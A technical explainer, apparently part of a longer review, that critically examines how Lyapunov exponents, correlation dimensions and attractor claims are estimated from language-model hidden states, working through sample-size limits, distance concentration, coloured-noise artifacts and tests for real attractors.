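| Ikeda map | 0.501 to 0.509 | 0.342 to 0.344 |

Values are in natural-log units. For the Ikeda map, resampling would give a very narrow interval around a value that is a third too low. Sandubete and Escot nevertheless offer a version of their estimator that draws Jacobians from random positions, and report that it gives the best results on average. When the state is a single value, as in their logistic-map example, the order of the Jacobians doesn't matter, but for larger states the objection of Ziehmann and colleagues applies.

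Cutting one recording into blocks and keeping the Jacobians in order avoids this mistake, but another bias remains. Finite-time exponents are on average larger than the limit they approach, and averaging over more blocks of the same length doesn't remove this bias. Ziehmann and colleagues suggest repeatedly altering the data within the measurement error and refitting the model each time. This shows how much measurement error affects the exponent for that stretch, but not how much the exponent would vary between stretches.

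Some researchers doubt that valid intervals are possible. *Chaotic data analysis*, a talk abstract, argues that errors from a poor embedding or uneven coverage of the attractor have no obvious probability model. Without such a model, nobody can say how often an interval would contain the true exponent, though the abstract adds that it is still possible to get a reasonable idea of the size of the uncertainty. The theory behind the neural-network test doesn't fully answer this objection, because it assumes that the chosen number of values determines the state.

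### Comparing recordings with each other

Arguably, researchers often don't need the true exponent. If they want to know whether one group of recordings is less stable than another, a bias that affects both groups equally cancels out. *PIDM-DP* uses the estimator this way, comparing its reconstructions with reference trajectories of the same length and analysing both with the same algorithm, so the low estimate of 0.573 is the appropriate target. Schreiber also sees some promise in such comparisons, for example between sick and healthy patients, provided the researchers standardize the measurement. He suggests that they can make these comparisons with simpler quantities, such as the time the curve takes to double from its starting value, without making any claim about chaos.

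Comparing groups does not cancel the bias if they differ in something that changes it, such as length, noise or autocorrelation. Suppose a language model writes 500 tokens on easy problems and 2,000 on hard ones, and the recorded values are pure noise in both cases. With three values per state, the false exponents would be 0.68 and 0.83, so the model would appear more chaotic on hard problems only because it wrote more. Cutting all recordings to the same length would fix this error, but a difference in autocorrelation could still cause another.

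Even a real difference between groups may be detectable without chaos theory. Schreiber notes that in some published comparisons, standard methods would have separated the groups equally well. A study of language models would therefore have to show that the exponent adds information beyond answer length and the variance and autocorrelation of the activations.

### Hidden states of language models

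So far, these estimators seem to be rare in research on language models. The closest use is in *Generalizing Dynamics Modeling More Easily from Representation Perspective* (2026), which trains an encoder network to turn observations of a changing system into hidden vectors. The paper computes a Rosenstein-style exponent from these vectors, using cosine similarity to find neighbours, and uses the result as a training objective. The published steps don't exclude neighbours that are close in time. That may be acceptable for a training signal, which only has to improve the encoder, but the number shouldn't be quoted as the observed system's exponent.

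*The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear and Does Not Descend* (2026) analyses a language model using nearest neighbours but does not compute an exponent. It averages the vectors of each vocabulary token in Pythia-160M over 25,000 Wikipedia articles and follows these averages through the layers. It reduces the vectors from 768 dimensions to 16 to make neighbours usable, then predicts each token's next move from the moves of the 64 nearest tokens. It compares these predictions with null models that ignore the token's position.

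The same study also measured the error in the tokens' average positions. For a token that appeared only five times, the error was 40 percent of the typical distance between tokens, compared with 2 percent for tokens that appeared more than a thousand times. Selection would therefore badly bias an exponent based on the neighbours of rare tokens, since many of those neighbours would be close only by chance.

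Token-wise trajectories are even less suitable, because the vector at one layer can nearly repeat when the model's full state does not. Jaca and colleagues also found in their twin runs that distances saturate extremely fast, which leaves few steps for estimating an exponent. Fitting a model does not solve the shortage of data, because a single Jacobian for vectors of 4,096 numbers has about 17 million entries, while a recording of 1,000 tokens contains only about 4 million numbers.

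These difficulties are mostly avoidable, because anyone who can save a language model's hidden states can usually run the model again, and often has its weights too. Farid used exact derivatives to estimate how strongly each layer of a small model can stretch a gap, and needed only a two-core processor with 7 GB of memory. For a model that size, using derivatives on a laptop would measure the growth of small gaps better than estimating it from a single recording.

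## Dimension estimates from few points in many dimensions

Researchers also estimate the dimension of an attractor from the same saved activations. Physicists wanted this number because a low value suggests that a few variables drive a complicated signal. If a fluid's motion stays on a set with 2.4 dimensions, three variables might be enough to model it. Jaca and colleagues estimated this dimension for their reasoning model and described the last layer's activations as consistent with low-dimensional chaos. They had at most 3,096 points in a space of 1,536 dimensions.

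### Counting close pairs

The standard method counts pairs of points that lie close together. If points fill a line evenly, halving the distance that counts as close halves the number of close pairs. On a surface, halving it leaves about a quarter of the pairs, and in a solid about an eighth. The share of pairs closer than $r$ is proportional to $r^D$, where $D$ is the correlation dimension. $D$ need not be a whole number, and for the Lorenz system it is about 2.06.

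Grassberger and Procaccia turned this idea into an algorithm in 1983. Grassberger (2007), in *Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm*, defines the correlation sum of $N$ points as

$$C(r) = \frac{\text{number of pairs closer than } r}{N(N-1)/2}.$$

The analyst plots $\log C(r)$ against $\log r$, looks for a straight stretch and takes its slope as the dimension.

The dimension is defined as the slope in the limit of tiny distances, but a finite recording has no pairs of points that close together. Schreiber (1999) points out that any finite set of points has dimension zero, so every estimate extrapolates from larger distances. Grassberger calls the problem inherently ill-posed. Analysts also tend to choose by hand the straight part of the curve where they measure the slope, and *Towards automated extraction and characterization of scaling regions in dynamical systems* (2021) describes this choice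 as subjective and open to confirmation bias.

### How the number of points limits the answer

The correlation sum can't exceed 1, and its smallest value above zero is a single pair, or about $2/N^2$. Over one decade, meaning a tenfold range of distances, the slope is simply the change in $\log_{10} C$. It therefore can't exceed

$$\log_{10} 1 - \log_{10}\frac{2}{N^2} = 2\log_{10} N - 0.3.$$

Eckmann and Ruelle published this limit in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems* (1992). Researchers usually quote it without the 0.3. The limit is 6 for 1,000 points, 8 for 10,000, and 7.0 for 3,096 tokens, regardless of the true dimension.

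*Estimating fractal dimensions* (Datseris, Kottlarz and colleagues, 2021) gives the largest dimension that can be estimated from $N$ points as $2\log N/\log(1/\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the smallest distance in the fit divided by the largest. This limit is twice as high for a slope measured over half a decade of distances as for one measured over a full decade, so a reported dimension means little without the range of distances used in the fit.

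In practice the limit is lower, because one close pair is not enough to estimate a slope. Points near the edge of a set also have fewer neighbours than points inside it, which flattens the curve at large distances. Theiler (1990), in *Estimating the Fractal Dimension of Chaotic Time Series*, derives a formula for this effect in a cube filled evenly with points, measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. For a ten-dimensional cube, the formula gives a slope of only 6.7 at a distance of half the side length.

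Several researchers have proposed stricter rules. Smith (1988), in *Intrinsic limits on dimension calculations*, derived one by combining the edge effect with the gap between nearest neighbours. It requires about 3 million points in four dimensions, and Kugiumtzis and colleagues report that others rejected it as far too conservative. Hong and Hong (1994), in *An Amendment to the Fundamental Limits on Dimension Calculations*, require more than $\sqrt{2}\,(\sqrt{27.5})^D$ points. Tsonis and colleagues, building on work by Nerenberg and Essex, require about $10^{2+0.4D}$ points.

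| Rule | Highest dimension with 3,096 points | Points needed for dimension 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Eckmann and Ruelle, over one decade | 7.0 | 3,200 |
| Hong and Hong | 4.6 | 154,000 |
| Tsonis and colleagues | 3.7 | 63,000 |
| Eckmann and Ruelle, for Lyapunov exponents | 3.5 | 10 million |

The last row is stricter because estimating an exponent requires close neighbours around each state, while estimating a dimension requires only enough close pairs anywhere in the recording. A given state has about $N/10^D$ expected neighbours within a tenth of the attractor's width. For this to reach 1, $N$ must be about $10^D$, the square of the number required to estimate the dimension.

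Tests suggest that the stricter rules for estimating dimension can require more points than necessary. Datseris and colleagues used a chaotic weather model with eight variables and an attractor of dimension 6.9. With 500 points they obtained a slope of 5.6 to 5.9, close to the one-decade limit of 5.4. With 10,000 points, far fewer than the 63,000 that Tsonis and colleagues would require, the interval was 5.5 to 7.5, which includes the true value. Albano, Mees and colleagues had also argued, in *Data Requirements for Reliable Estimation of Correlation Dimensions*, that fairly small data sets can be enough for many experimental systems. But an estimate close to the limit is best read as a lower bound, since a much higher dimension would give the same result. Theiler doubts that anyone can estimate a dimension above about eight directly from a recording.

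A researcher who knows the system's rule doesn't have to count pairs. Kaplan and Yorke proposed a formula that uses the Lyapunov exponents, ordered from largest to smallest:

$$D_L = j + \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_j}{|\lambda_{j+1}|}$$

Here $j$ is the largest number of exponents whose sum is still positive or zero. The Lorenz system's exponents are 0.906, 0 and −14.57, so $D_L = 2 + 0.906/14.57 = 2.06$, the same as its correlation dimension. Nobody has proved that the formula always gives the attractor's dimension, but it works in systems too complex for pair counting. Datseris and colleagues list a value of 27.7 for a 32-variable version of the weather model. The formula is a better method than pair counting for looped transformers, whose exponents researchers can compute from exact derivatives.

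### Rebuilding a state from past values

Delay embedding works because past values contain information about unmeasured variables. For example, two successive angles of a pendulum can be used to calculate its speed. In 1981, Floris Takens proved that successive values of almost any single measurement can reproduce a smooth system's attractor without merging different states. Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli extended the result to fractal attractors in 1991. The number of values, $m$, has to be more than twice the attractor's dimension. For instance, curves are one-dimensional, and two of them often cross in a plane but almost always miss each other in three-dimensional space.

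Kugiumtzis and colleagues illustrate this with the Hénon map, whose attractor has dimension 1.26. When they plotted pairs of values taken two steps apart, the rebuilt attractor crossed itself. With three values per state, the crossings disappeared.

At a crossing, two different states look like neighbours. To find these false nearest neighbours, the analyst adds another value to every state and checks which neighbours move far apart. When hardly any do, $m$ is large enough. Noise also pushes neighbours apart, which makes the required $m$ look larger than it is.

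For dimension estimates, Theiler explains, $m$ only has to exceed $D$, because a few crossings hardly change the count of close pairs. Analysts therefore raise $m$ and look for the point where the slope stops rising. White noise has no attractor, so its slope keeps rising with $m$ in a long recording, but in a short one the slope eventually has to level off because the close pairs run out. With 1,000 points and a fit over one decade, the slope levels off below 6.

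Lyapunov exponents have the opposite problem, because using too many values creates false ones. An analyst who fits a rule to states of $m$ values gets $m$ exponents, even if the system has fewer. The logistic map $4x(1-x)$ has only one exponent, $\ln 2$. Suppose an analyst describes it with two successive values, $a$ and $b$. In every recorded pair, $b = 4a(1-a)$, so the following rule predicts the next pair perfectly for any number $c$:

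$$(a,\,b) \;\to\; \big(b,\;\; 4b(1-b) + c\,[\,b - 4a(1-a)\,]\big)$$

The square bracket is zero at every recorded point, so the data can't determine $c$. But if a small disturbance moves the state off the curve and makes the bracket equal to $u$, the bracket is $cu$ one step later. The second exponent is therefore $\ln|c|$, and its value depends entirely on noise and the fitting method. If $c$ is 3, this spurious exponent is 1.10, and the analyst would report it as the largest exponent instead of the true value, 0.69.

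Kugiumtzis and colleagues describe checking for spurious exponents by adding artificial noise several times and repeating the calculation. The exponents that change most are probably spurious. A rule fitted to activation vectors of 1,536 numbers would have 1,536 exponents, and if the attractor had seven dimensions, nearly all would be spurious. Exact derivatives avoid this problem because the network itself determines what happens to a disturbed state.

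### Whether activation vectors need embedding

Ordinary text generation has no fixed attractor to reconstruct using Takens' theorem, because the context keeps growing. This is true even though each activation vector already contains many measurements taken at the same moment. If a system had a fixed rule and an attractor of fewer than 768 dimensions, 1,536 typical measurements of this kind would be enough to tell its states apart without embedding.

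Jaca and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They conclude that one token's vector mostly holds information about that token, and argue that their sliding windows make the analysis more like delay embedding. But in a long answer, even a window of 16 tokens, which contains 24,576 numbers, leaves out most of the context. Their formula for the dimension compares single vectors rather than windows.

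In *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025) tested embedding on another kind of vector, a model's log-probabilities for every possible next token. Joining several successive vectors made almost no difference to the dimension once they allowed for the added noise. They suggest that a single vector already contains much of the text's long-term structure. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, since the dimension can be correct even when different states overlap. A more direct test would check whether positions in a text with nearly equal vectors are followed by nearly equal vectors.

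### When all distances are almost the same

Random points in a space with many dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart. For example, suppose 1,000 vectors each contain 1,536 independent numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of 1,536 squared differences that average 2 each, so it is about 3,072, and the distance is about 55.4. The standard deviation of the distances is only about 1.0 because large and small differences mostly cancel out in the sum.

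The distances from any one vector to the other 999 have a slightly smaller standard deviation, about 0.87, because they all share that vector. The nearest neighbour is typically 3.24 standard deviations below the average distance, or about 52.6 away. If the two neighbours later move apart to the average distance of 55.4, the logarithm of their distance rises by only $\ln(55.4/52.6)$, or 0.05. With a true exponent of 0.1 per token, they would reach that average in half a token, so no neighbour-based estimator can measure a growth rate in such data.

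Distance concentration also distorts the correlation sum. The closest of all 499,500 pairs is about 50.7 apart, so $C(r)$ rises from a single pair to half of all pairs while $r$ grows by only 9 percent, giving an average slope of about 140. The one-decade limit doesn't apply because the distances cover much less than a decade. The curve for independent random vectors is therefore so steep that almost any other data look low-dimensional in comparison.

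Real activations are less uniform. In many transformers, a few coordinates are much larger than the rest and many others vary together, so most of the variance lies in relatively few directions. Researchers call this low effective rank. One way to count the directions that matter is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \cdots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \cdots},$$

where the $\lambda$s are now the variances along the principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most. For the random vectors above, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 1,536. If one coordinate had a variance of 1,536 and the others kept a variance of 1, it would fall to about 4.

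That single coordinate would then contribute half of the average squared distance, and distances would vary much more. Two vectors that had the same value in it would still be about 55 apart because of the other 1,535 coordinates. The slope at large distances would mostly reflect that one coordinate, while the slope at small distances would reflect the noise in the rest.

A common remedy is to keep only the first few principal components. This spreads the distances out again, but it also limits the estimate, since data in three components can't have a dimension above 3. Even the 1,000 independent random vectors would become a three-dimensional cloud. States that differ only in the discarded directions would become false neighbours, and if they separated at the next step, they would raise an estimated exponent. Researchers who project the data should therefore check whether the estimate keeps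 rising as they include more components.

### The climate attractor and coloured noise

In 1984, Nicolis and Nicolis reported that the long-term climate had an attractor of dimension 3.1, which suggested that as few as four variables might describe it. They used a deep-sea sediment record with 184 measurements, expanded to 500 points by interpolation. Interpolation adds points along smooth curves between the real measurements, but no information about the climate. Pairs of points on the same curve scale like points on a line, which can lower the slope used to estimate the dimension.

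Grassberger re-examined the claim of a three-dimensional climate in 1986 and found no good evidence of a low-dimensional attractor. Kugiumtzis and colleagues list dimension estimates of 4.8 from his analysis and 5.8 from Vautard and Ghil in 1989, each based on 230 points. The one-decade limit for 230 points is 4.7, so a process with hundreds of dimensions could have given similar values. Kugiumtzis and colleagues do not include the climate results among the estimates they consider possibly reliable, and Datseris and colleagues describe the original claim as incorrect.

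More data would not necessarily have settled the matter. In 1989, Osborne and Provenzale showed that coloured noise, a random signal whose slow fluctuations are stronger than its fast ones, can have a finite correlation dimension. If the noise's power at frequency $f$ is proportional to $1/f^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 1 and 3, the dimension is $2/(\alpha-1)$ once the embedding has enough values.

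A random walk, for which $\alpha$ is 2, shows why. After $k$ steps, its typical distance from the start is proportional to $\sqrt{k}$, so most pairs of points closer than $r$ are less than some multiple of $r^2$ steps apart. The number of such pairs is proportional to $r^2$, so the slope is 2. The points are close in space because they are close in time, and the walk never has to return to an earlier state. Grassberger considers such pairs one of the most common causes of false claims of low-dimensional attractors.

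The same thing happens with vectors that have as many coordinates as a model's activations. Suppose each vector is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh random noise, scaled to keep the variance of every coordinate at 1. The distance between vectors $k$ steps apart is then typically $55.4\sqrt{1-0.9^k}$, which is 17.5 for one step and 44.7 for ten. There are about ten times as many pairs within ten steps as there are adjacent pairs, so the slope of log pair count against log distance between those two points is $1/\log_{10}(44.7/17.5)$, or about 2.5.

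| Sequence of 1,000 vectors, each with 1,536 numbers | Slope at small distances |
|---|---|
| Independent random vectors | About 140 |
| 0.9 times the previous vector plus noise | About 2.5 |
| The same, ignoring pairs within 50 steps | Over 100 |
| Random walk | 2 |

None of these sequences has a low-dimensional attractor. Ignoring pairs that are close in time corrects the second case, but not the random walk, where nearness in space depends on nearness in time throughout the recording. Grassberger recommends plotting how far apart in time the pairs that are close in space are. If most of them come from neighbouring moments, the slope describes how smoothly the signal moves and gives little information about an attractor.

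### The dimension of a reasoning model's activations

Jaca and colleagues compared correlation curves for random vectors, the model's first-layer vectors and its last-layer vectors. The first-layer curve closely resembled the random one, apart from the effects of repeated tokens. The last-layer curve had a scaling pattern that they associate with low-dimensional deterministic chaos.

With 3,096 points, a fit over one decade of distances can't give a dimension above 7. The paper emphasizes that its estimate is orders of magnitude below 1,536, but even 7 is less than a two-hundredth of 1,536. The estimate could have been much higher only if the fit covered a narrow range of distances, as it has to for independent random vectors.

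The comparison with random vectors shows that last-layer activations are not independent noise, which is expected because neighbouring tokens belong to the same sentence and topic. The table above shows that correlated noise would also differ sharply from independent vectors. Jaca and colleagues' formula counts every pair of different tokens, including adjacent ones. Repeating the analysis without pairs that are close in time would show how much of the result comes from the correlation between nearby tokens.

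Even then, the curve could not show that the motion is deterministic. *Distinguishing between low dimensional dynamics* (1992) notes that methods based on the correlation integral don't explicitly use the order of the points. Shuffling the last-layer vectors would remove any rule leading from one vector to the next, but all the distances between them, and therefore the curve, would stay the same.

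In an appendix to the study, Jaca and colleagues also applied the method to the model's table of about 150,000 token embeddings, and again found a much lower dimension than for random vectors. A vocabulary has no dynamics, so the low value must come from how the embeddings are arranged. The low dimension of the last-layer vectors could also come from their arrangement, for example if positions with similar next-token predictions form clusters.

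The estimated dimension also changed with the distance measure. A true correlation dimension should be the same for all the usual distance measures, so the slopes may have been fitted at distances too large for the definition to apply. Part of the difference could be harmless, because cosine distance halves a dimension estimate for the same reason that it doubles an exponent. A ratio of about 2 between the Euclidean and cosine estimates would support this explanation.

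When Jaca and colleagues sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.6 instead of decoding greedily, the last-layer scaling broke down, while the first layer hardly changed. They take this as further evidence of deterministic chaos that randomness suppresses. But a given text produces the same activations however its tokens were chosen, so the difference must come from the texts. Greedy decoding often produces more repetition, and repeated phrases create pairs of activations that are close together. Jaca and colleagues also found grid-like patterns in plots of recurring activations when the model wrote lists or repeated templates. Comparing greedy and sampled texts with equal amounts of repetition would help show whether chaos or repetition explains the difference.

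Jaca and colleagues are more cautious about the dimension estimate than about its interpretation. They describe it as an indicator of structure rather than a precise measurement, and recommend using such quantities mainly for comparisons. Their comparison between layers fits that purpose. It suggests that the last layer arranges tokens in a more structured way than the first, but it does not suggest that the last layer has a chaotic attractor.

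Du and Tanaka-Ishii use the correlation dimension to compare texts, and this comparison doesn't require an attractor. For well-trained models, the average dimension of the log-probability vectors was about 6.5 on encyclopedia articles, 1.8 on highly repetitive text, and typically above 10 on shuffled words. Because people wrote the articles, the vectors computed on them are not a trajectory that the model produced by its own rule. An earlier paper, *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold* (2024), warns that the dimension is hard to interpret without a rigorous definition of language as a dynamical system.

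The limit on the slope also applies to these comparisons. The articles had roughly 10,000 tokens, for which the one-decade limit is 8, so the limit did not necessarily determine their average of 6.5. In another test, Du and Tanaka-Ishii asked eight models to continue a list of random names to a total length of about 1,024 tokens. The highest value was 8.89, well above the one-decade limit of 6, so the fit must have covered less than a 4.5-fold range of distances. Ranking the models by these values could still be useful, because the ranking closely followed their scores on a benchmark of long-text completion, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

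## What it takes to show an attractor

A correlation dimension describes an attractor only if the system has one. Research on language models uses "attractor" for several different findings, including layers that seem to undo a disturbance, prompts on one subject that end up close together, and texts that repeat. The definition is stricter. It requires a set of states that the dynamics map to itself and that nearby states approach, and researchers can test both conditions.

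### Four tests

The map $x \to 3.2x(1-x)$ shows why one test is not enough. A run that starts at exactly 0.6875 stays there. But the slope at that point is −1.2, so a push of 0.001 grows by about 20 percent per step, until the run alternates between 0.513 and 0.799. That pair of values is an attractor. Almost every start between 0 and 1 leads to it, and the slopes at the two values multiply to 0.16, so a small push away from the pair shrinks to 16 percent of its size every two steps.

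| Test | How to run it | What can pass without an attractor |
|---|---|---|
| The set maps to itself | Start inside the set and apply the rule many times | A fixed point that repels its neighbours |
| Pushed states return | Push in many directions and measure distance in the full state | A push that looks smaller only because the state has grown |
| A region of starts reaches it | Choose starting states without reference to the set | Starts that were already similar |
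| It persists | Run for much longer than a typical visit, with the input fixed or removed | A place where trajectories linger before leaving |

A language model's trajectory can linger where no attractor exists. The soft-token map repeatedly feeds a model its average predicted embedding, and one of its cycles, which writes "is it", disappears at a critical steering strength. Jones found that trajectories just past that strength still move slowly through the region where the cycle used to be. A full passage took 71 rounds of "is it" at 0.00001 beyond the critical value and 144 rounds at 0.000003 beyond it. Anyone who stopped after 200 tokens could have mistaken the slow passage for a stable cycle.

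Neuroscientists face the same problem, because they suspect that some networks of neurons store a memory or a sense of direction in an attractor. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) reviews such networks. Good evidence for an attractor is that activity stays within a small set of states, even without its usual input, and returns to that set after a disturbance. Sleep removes the input naturally, and Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the cells that track a mouse's head direction keep to the same ring of activity patterns in REM sleep as in waking. To test for return, Inagaki and colleagues briefly silenced neurons in mice that were preparing a movement to the left or right. The activity then went back to one of two end states, sometimes the wrong one.

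### Layers that seem to correct a disturbance

Fernando and Guitchounts applied this approach to Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the last token's vector for each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages at 64 points, two in each layer, and reported attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers. Part of their evidence is continuity, measured by how strongly a coordinate's values at consecutive points correlate across passages. For a typical coordinate, the correlation was above 0.8.

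The residual stream makes a high correlation between consecutive steps likely, since each step adds an update to the existing vector. If the update is uncorrelated with the old value, the correlation between the old and new values is $1/\sqrt{1+u^2}$, where $u$ is the standard deviation of the update divided by that of the old value. This correlation is above 0.8 when $u$ is below 0.75.

They also plotted each coordinate against its rate of change and counted an average of 10.7 rotations, which they compare to unstable periodic orbits. Most fluctuating signals circle clockwise in such a plot, because a value rises whenever its rate of change is positive. Their control shuffled the layers, which removes both the continuity between layers and the rotations. A random walk would be a better control because it keeps the continuity and also tends to circle.

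Their perturbation test is closer to what the definition requires. They ran the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." and replaced the activations at a chosen layer with vectors from a grid, typically 10 by 10, that covered the first two principal components. Then they followed the disturbed paths through the next 12 recording points. Paths disturbed at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered best. Those from layer 0 often ended up far from the normal path, and the effect at layer 31 was even more drastic. These results suggest attractor-like behaviour in the middle of the network, although the abstract places it in the lower layers.

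A path can return in two components and stay far away in the other 4,094. The residual stream's norm also grows with depth, so a displacement can seem to vanish on a plot without shrinking. And if the earlier tokens' vectors are intact, attention can copy the original information back, which would be recovery from the input rather than attraction. Blocking attention to the prompt after the push would be the counterpart of the sleep experiment.

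*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026), a follow-up that uses exact derivatives, multiplies the Jacobians of all the layers. It then measures the effective rank of the product, which counts directions weighted by how strongly the product stretches them. The effective rank was 6.7 out of a possible 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. In OLMo 3 7B it was about 326 with random weights and 42 after training, so training causes much of the narrowing.

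Effective rank only compares directions with each other, so narrowing doesn't establish attraction. If a network stretched seven directions a thousandfold and left all the others unchanged, its effective rank would be about 7.1, yet no disturbance would shrink. Each layer of an ordinary transformer also applies a different rule, so even a real recovery from a disturbance over several layers would be error correction, not an attractor in the strict sense. Looped models that converge are the exception, because they apply the same rule repeatedly.

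### Curves that principal components create

Fernando and Guitchounts also found that the average path through the layers is a smooth curve in the first two principal components. A random walk also looks smooth in this projection. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a long random walk in many dimensions, projected onto its principal components, traces Lissajous curves, which combine waves of different frequencies, and that the first few components hold most of the variance.

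Independent steps of a random walk in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of two positions, measured from the start of the walk, is proportional to the number of steps they share. Principal components depend only on these dot products. After the analyst subtracts the average position, component $k$ of an $n$-step walk follows $\cos(\pi k t/n)$ at step $t$ and holds a share $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ of the variance. The first component is half a wave and the second is a full wave. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola.

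Smooth noise has a similar effect. Shinn (2023) showed that smooth data tend to have wave-like principal components even when nothing in the data oscillates. If the correlation between two moments depends only on how far apart they are, the components are approximately sines and cosines. Small shifts in timing between otherwise similar signals also produce waves. In a commentary on this work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that methods like principal component analysis optimize particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

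The table shows the calculated shares for 64 vectors, each with many more than 64 coordinates. In the smooth noise, each vector is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise. If the vectors were independent, each component's share would be about 1.6 percent.

| Component | Random walk | Smooth noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 26% |
| 2 | 15% | 18% |
| 3 | 7% | 12% |
| 4 | 4% | 8% |

A curved path through 64 points of a residual stream is therefore to be expected even without an attractor. Independent random walks don't explain why 1,000 passages followed similar paths, but a mechanism simpler than attraction does. If each layer added a fixed vector regardless of the text, all prompts would move in parallel, and a displaced prompt would stay displaced by the same amount.

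In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (2025), Sarfati and colleagues describe such paths without using attractors. They also found that trajectories cluster along a low-dimensional surface, but they approximate the motion with a stochastic equation that has a few parameters fitted to the data. Anyone claiming an attractor would have to predict something that this kind of equation does not, such as how a trajectory responds to a push.

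### When the attractor is an average

Chytas and Singh start from the textbook definition and propose that layers act as an iterated function system, a collection of contracting maps that, applied repeatedly, draw any starting state towards one set. But they compute a concept's attractor by averaging the hidden states of prompts about that concept. They choose the layer that maximizes the distance between different concepts' averages minus the distance of prompts from their own concept's average. The same steps would find cluster centres in any collection of vectors.

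The choice of layer counts against persistence. The clusters for fictional worlds, such as Harry Potter and Star Wars, are clearest at layer 24 of 32. Separation is therefore lower in later layers, so the prompts don't stay as tightly grouped.

Chytas and Singh also fit a single map that should carry the vectors from layer 0 to the chosen layer when applied repeatedly. The fit allows only contracting maps, so it would return one whatever the vectors were. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, a general map of this type has about 17 million parameters, while their fictional-worlds example has seven prompts per world.

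Their measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which ignores length, so two vectors can become more similar by this measure while moving farther apart. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles are about 1.4 apart. If they grow to length 20 while the angle between them narrows to 20 degrees, they are about 7 apart.

The average may also be a point that no prompt comes near. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that in high dimensions, a random walk pulled towards a minimum gets trapped at a fixed distance from it. With 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, that distance is about 64 and varies by only about 0.7. An attractor in such a noisy system would be more like a shell around the average than the average itself.

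The applications do work. When Chytas and Singh subtracted the toxicity average from every token's activation at layer 16, a toxicity score on a rewriting task fell from 71.6 to 37.7, but a text-overlap score fell from 73.2 to 61.3. In another test, they blocked answers about certain fictional authors whenever the activation was close enough to a stored average. On the largest set of authors, overlap with the answers the model was supposed to withhold fell from 97.7 to 19.5, while the model's general usefulness score fell only from 62.7 to 61.3.

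These results show that the averages carry information about a topic and that moving activations along them changes the output. An ordinary direction in activation space would explain both. If the averages are attractors, the effect of a small push should also fade, and a push past some threshold should carry the state to a different attractor. Varying the size of the push would test this. Chytas and Singh add the "visual attractor" back at every step to keep image descriptions accurate, because they believe the model drifts away from it. A state inside an attractor's basin should not need this repeated correction.

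### Texts that settle into loops

Repeated paraphrasing fits the definition better. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang and colleagues asked models to paraphrase a text and then keep paraphrasing the result. As Jaca and colleagues summarize it, the process converged to periodic cycles and reduced linguistic diversity. The model typically alternated between two wordings. This is a finding about text, although Chytas and Singh cite it as one about the output layer.

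If the instruction stays the same and each round starts with a fresh context, the text is the whole state and the same rule applies every time. With greedy decoding and a limit on length, the process must eventually enter a cycle, just as generation from a fixed window of tokens must. Since a cycle is guaranteed, the interesting result is how short it is. If each of a trillion possible texts led to another chosen at random, the average cycle would have about 600,000 steps. To test for attraction, a researcher could change a few words in one of the two wordings and check whether the process returns to the same pair.

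*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) uses "attractor" to describe properties of a text that a chain of models passes on. It reports that attractors were stronger when the task was less constrained, and that fine-tuning could shift an attractor's position. But a property is only part of a complete state, so a text's length could settle at 200 words while its content keeps changing.

A loop's behaviour can also depend on how the researcher sets it up. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) arranged tokens in a ring and repeatedly replaced each one with a model's prediction from a short window of neighbours. At near-zero temperature, 18 of 24 random starts in Pythia-410M led to the newline token, which is good evidence of an attracting fixed point with a large basin. But adding one beginning-of-text token to the model's input cut the most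 common token's share of the ring from 74 to 24 percent. The same test on GPT-2 medium led to 11 different end points.

Vera Zúñiga spent four months treating the resulting phase transition as a property of language models before tracing it to the procedure. The remedy was to vary the model while keeping the procedure fixed, then vary the procedure while keeping the model fixed. The most common token's share passed this check. Ranking ten models by it gave a similar order under six versions of the procedure, so it reflects something about the models.

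A repeating text doesn't show that the state is periodic when the state contains more than the text. In one of Jones's soft-token loops, the same seven most probable tokens repeated for 2,000 steps, but the largest Lyapunov exponent was positive, at 0.091 per step. At the last position in the text, the winning token's probability varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating. Of 182 chaotic settings on one line of temperatures, 65 produced an exactly repeating text.

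### Recurrence plots

A recurrence plot shows when a trajectory returns to places it has visited. Both axes are time, and a dot at $(i, j)$ means that the vectors at tokens $i$ and $j$ are closer than a threshold. Jaca and colleagues made such plots for their reasoning model and found structures in the last layer that resemble those of the Lorenz system. The plots for the first layer had mostly isolated dots.

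A diagonal line means that one stretch of the trajectory runs alongside another. In a chaotic system, the line ends when the two stretches separate, so many short diagonals suggest a positive exponent. In text, a diagonal can also come from a repeated phrase. If a model begins three suggestions with "Another option would be to", the activations match for the length of that phrase and then separate because the suggestions differ. Lists and templates produce grid-like patterns in the same way. Jaca and colleagues also found square blocks along the main diagonal, where the trajectory stays in one region for a while. These blocks often ended when the topic changed, but a slowly drifting random signal produces blocks too.

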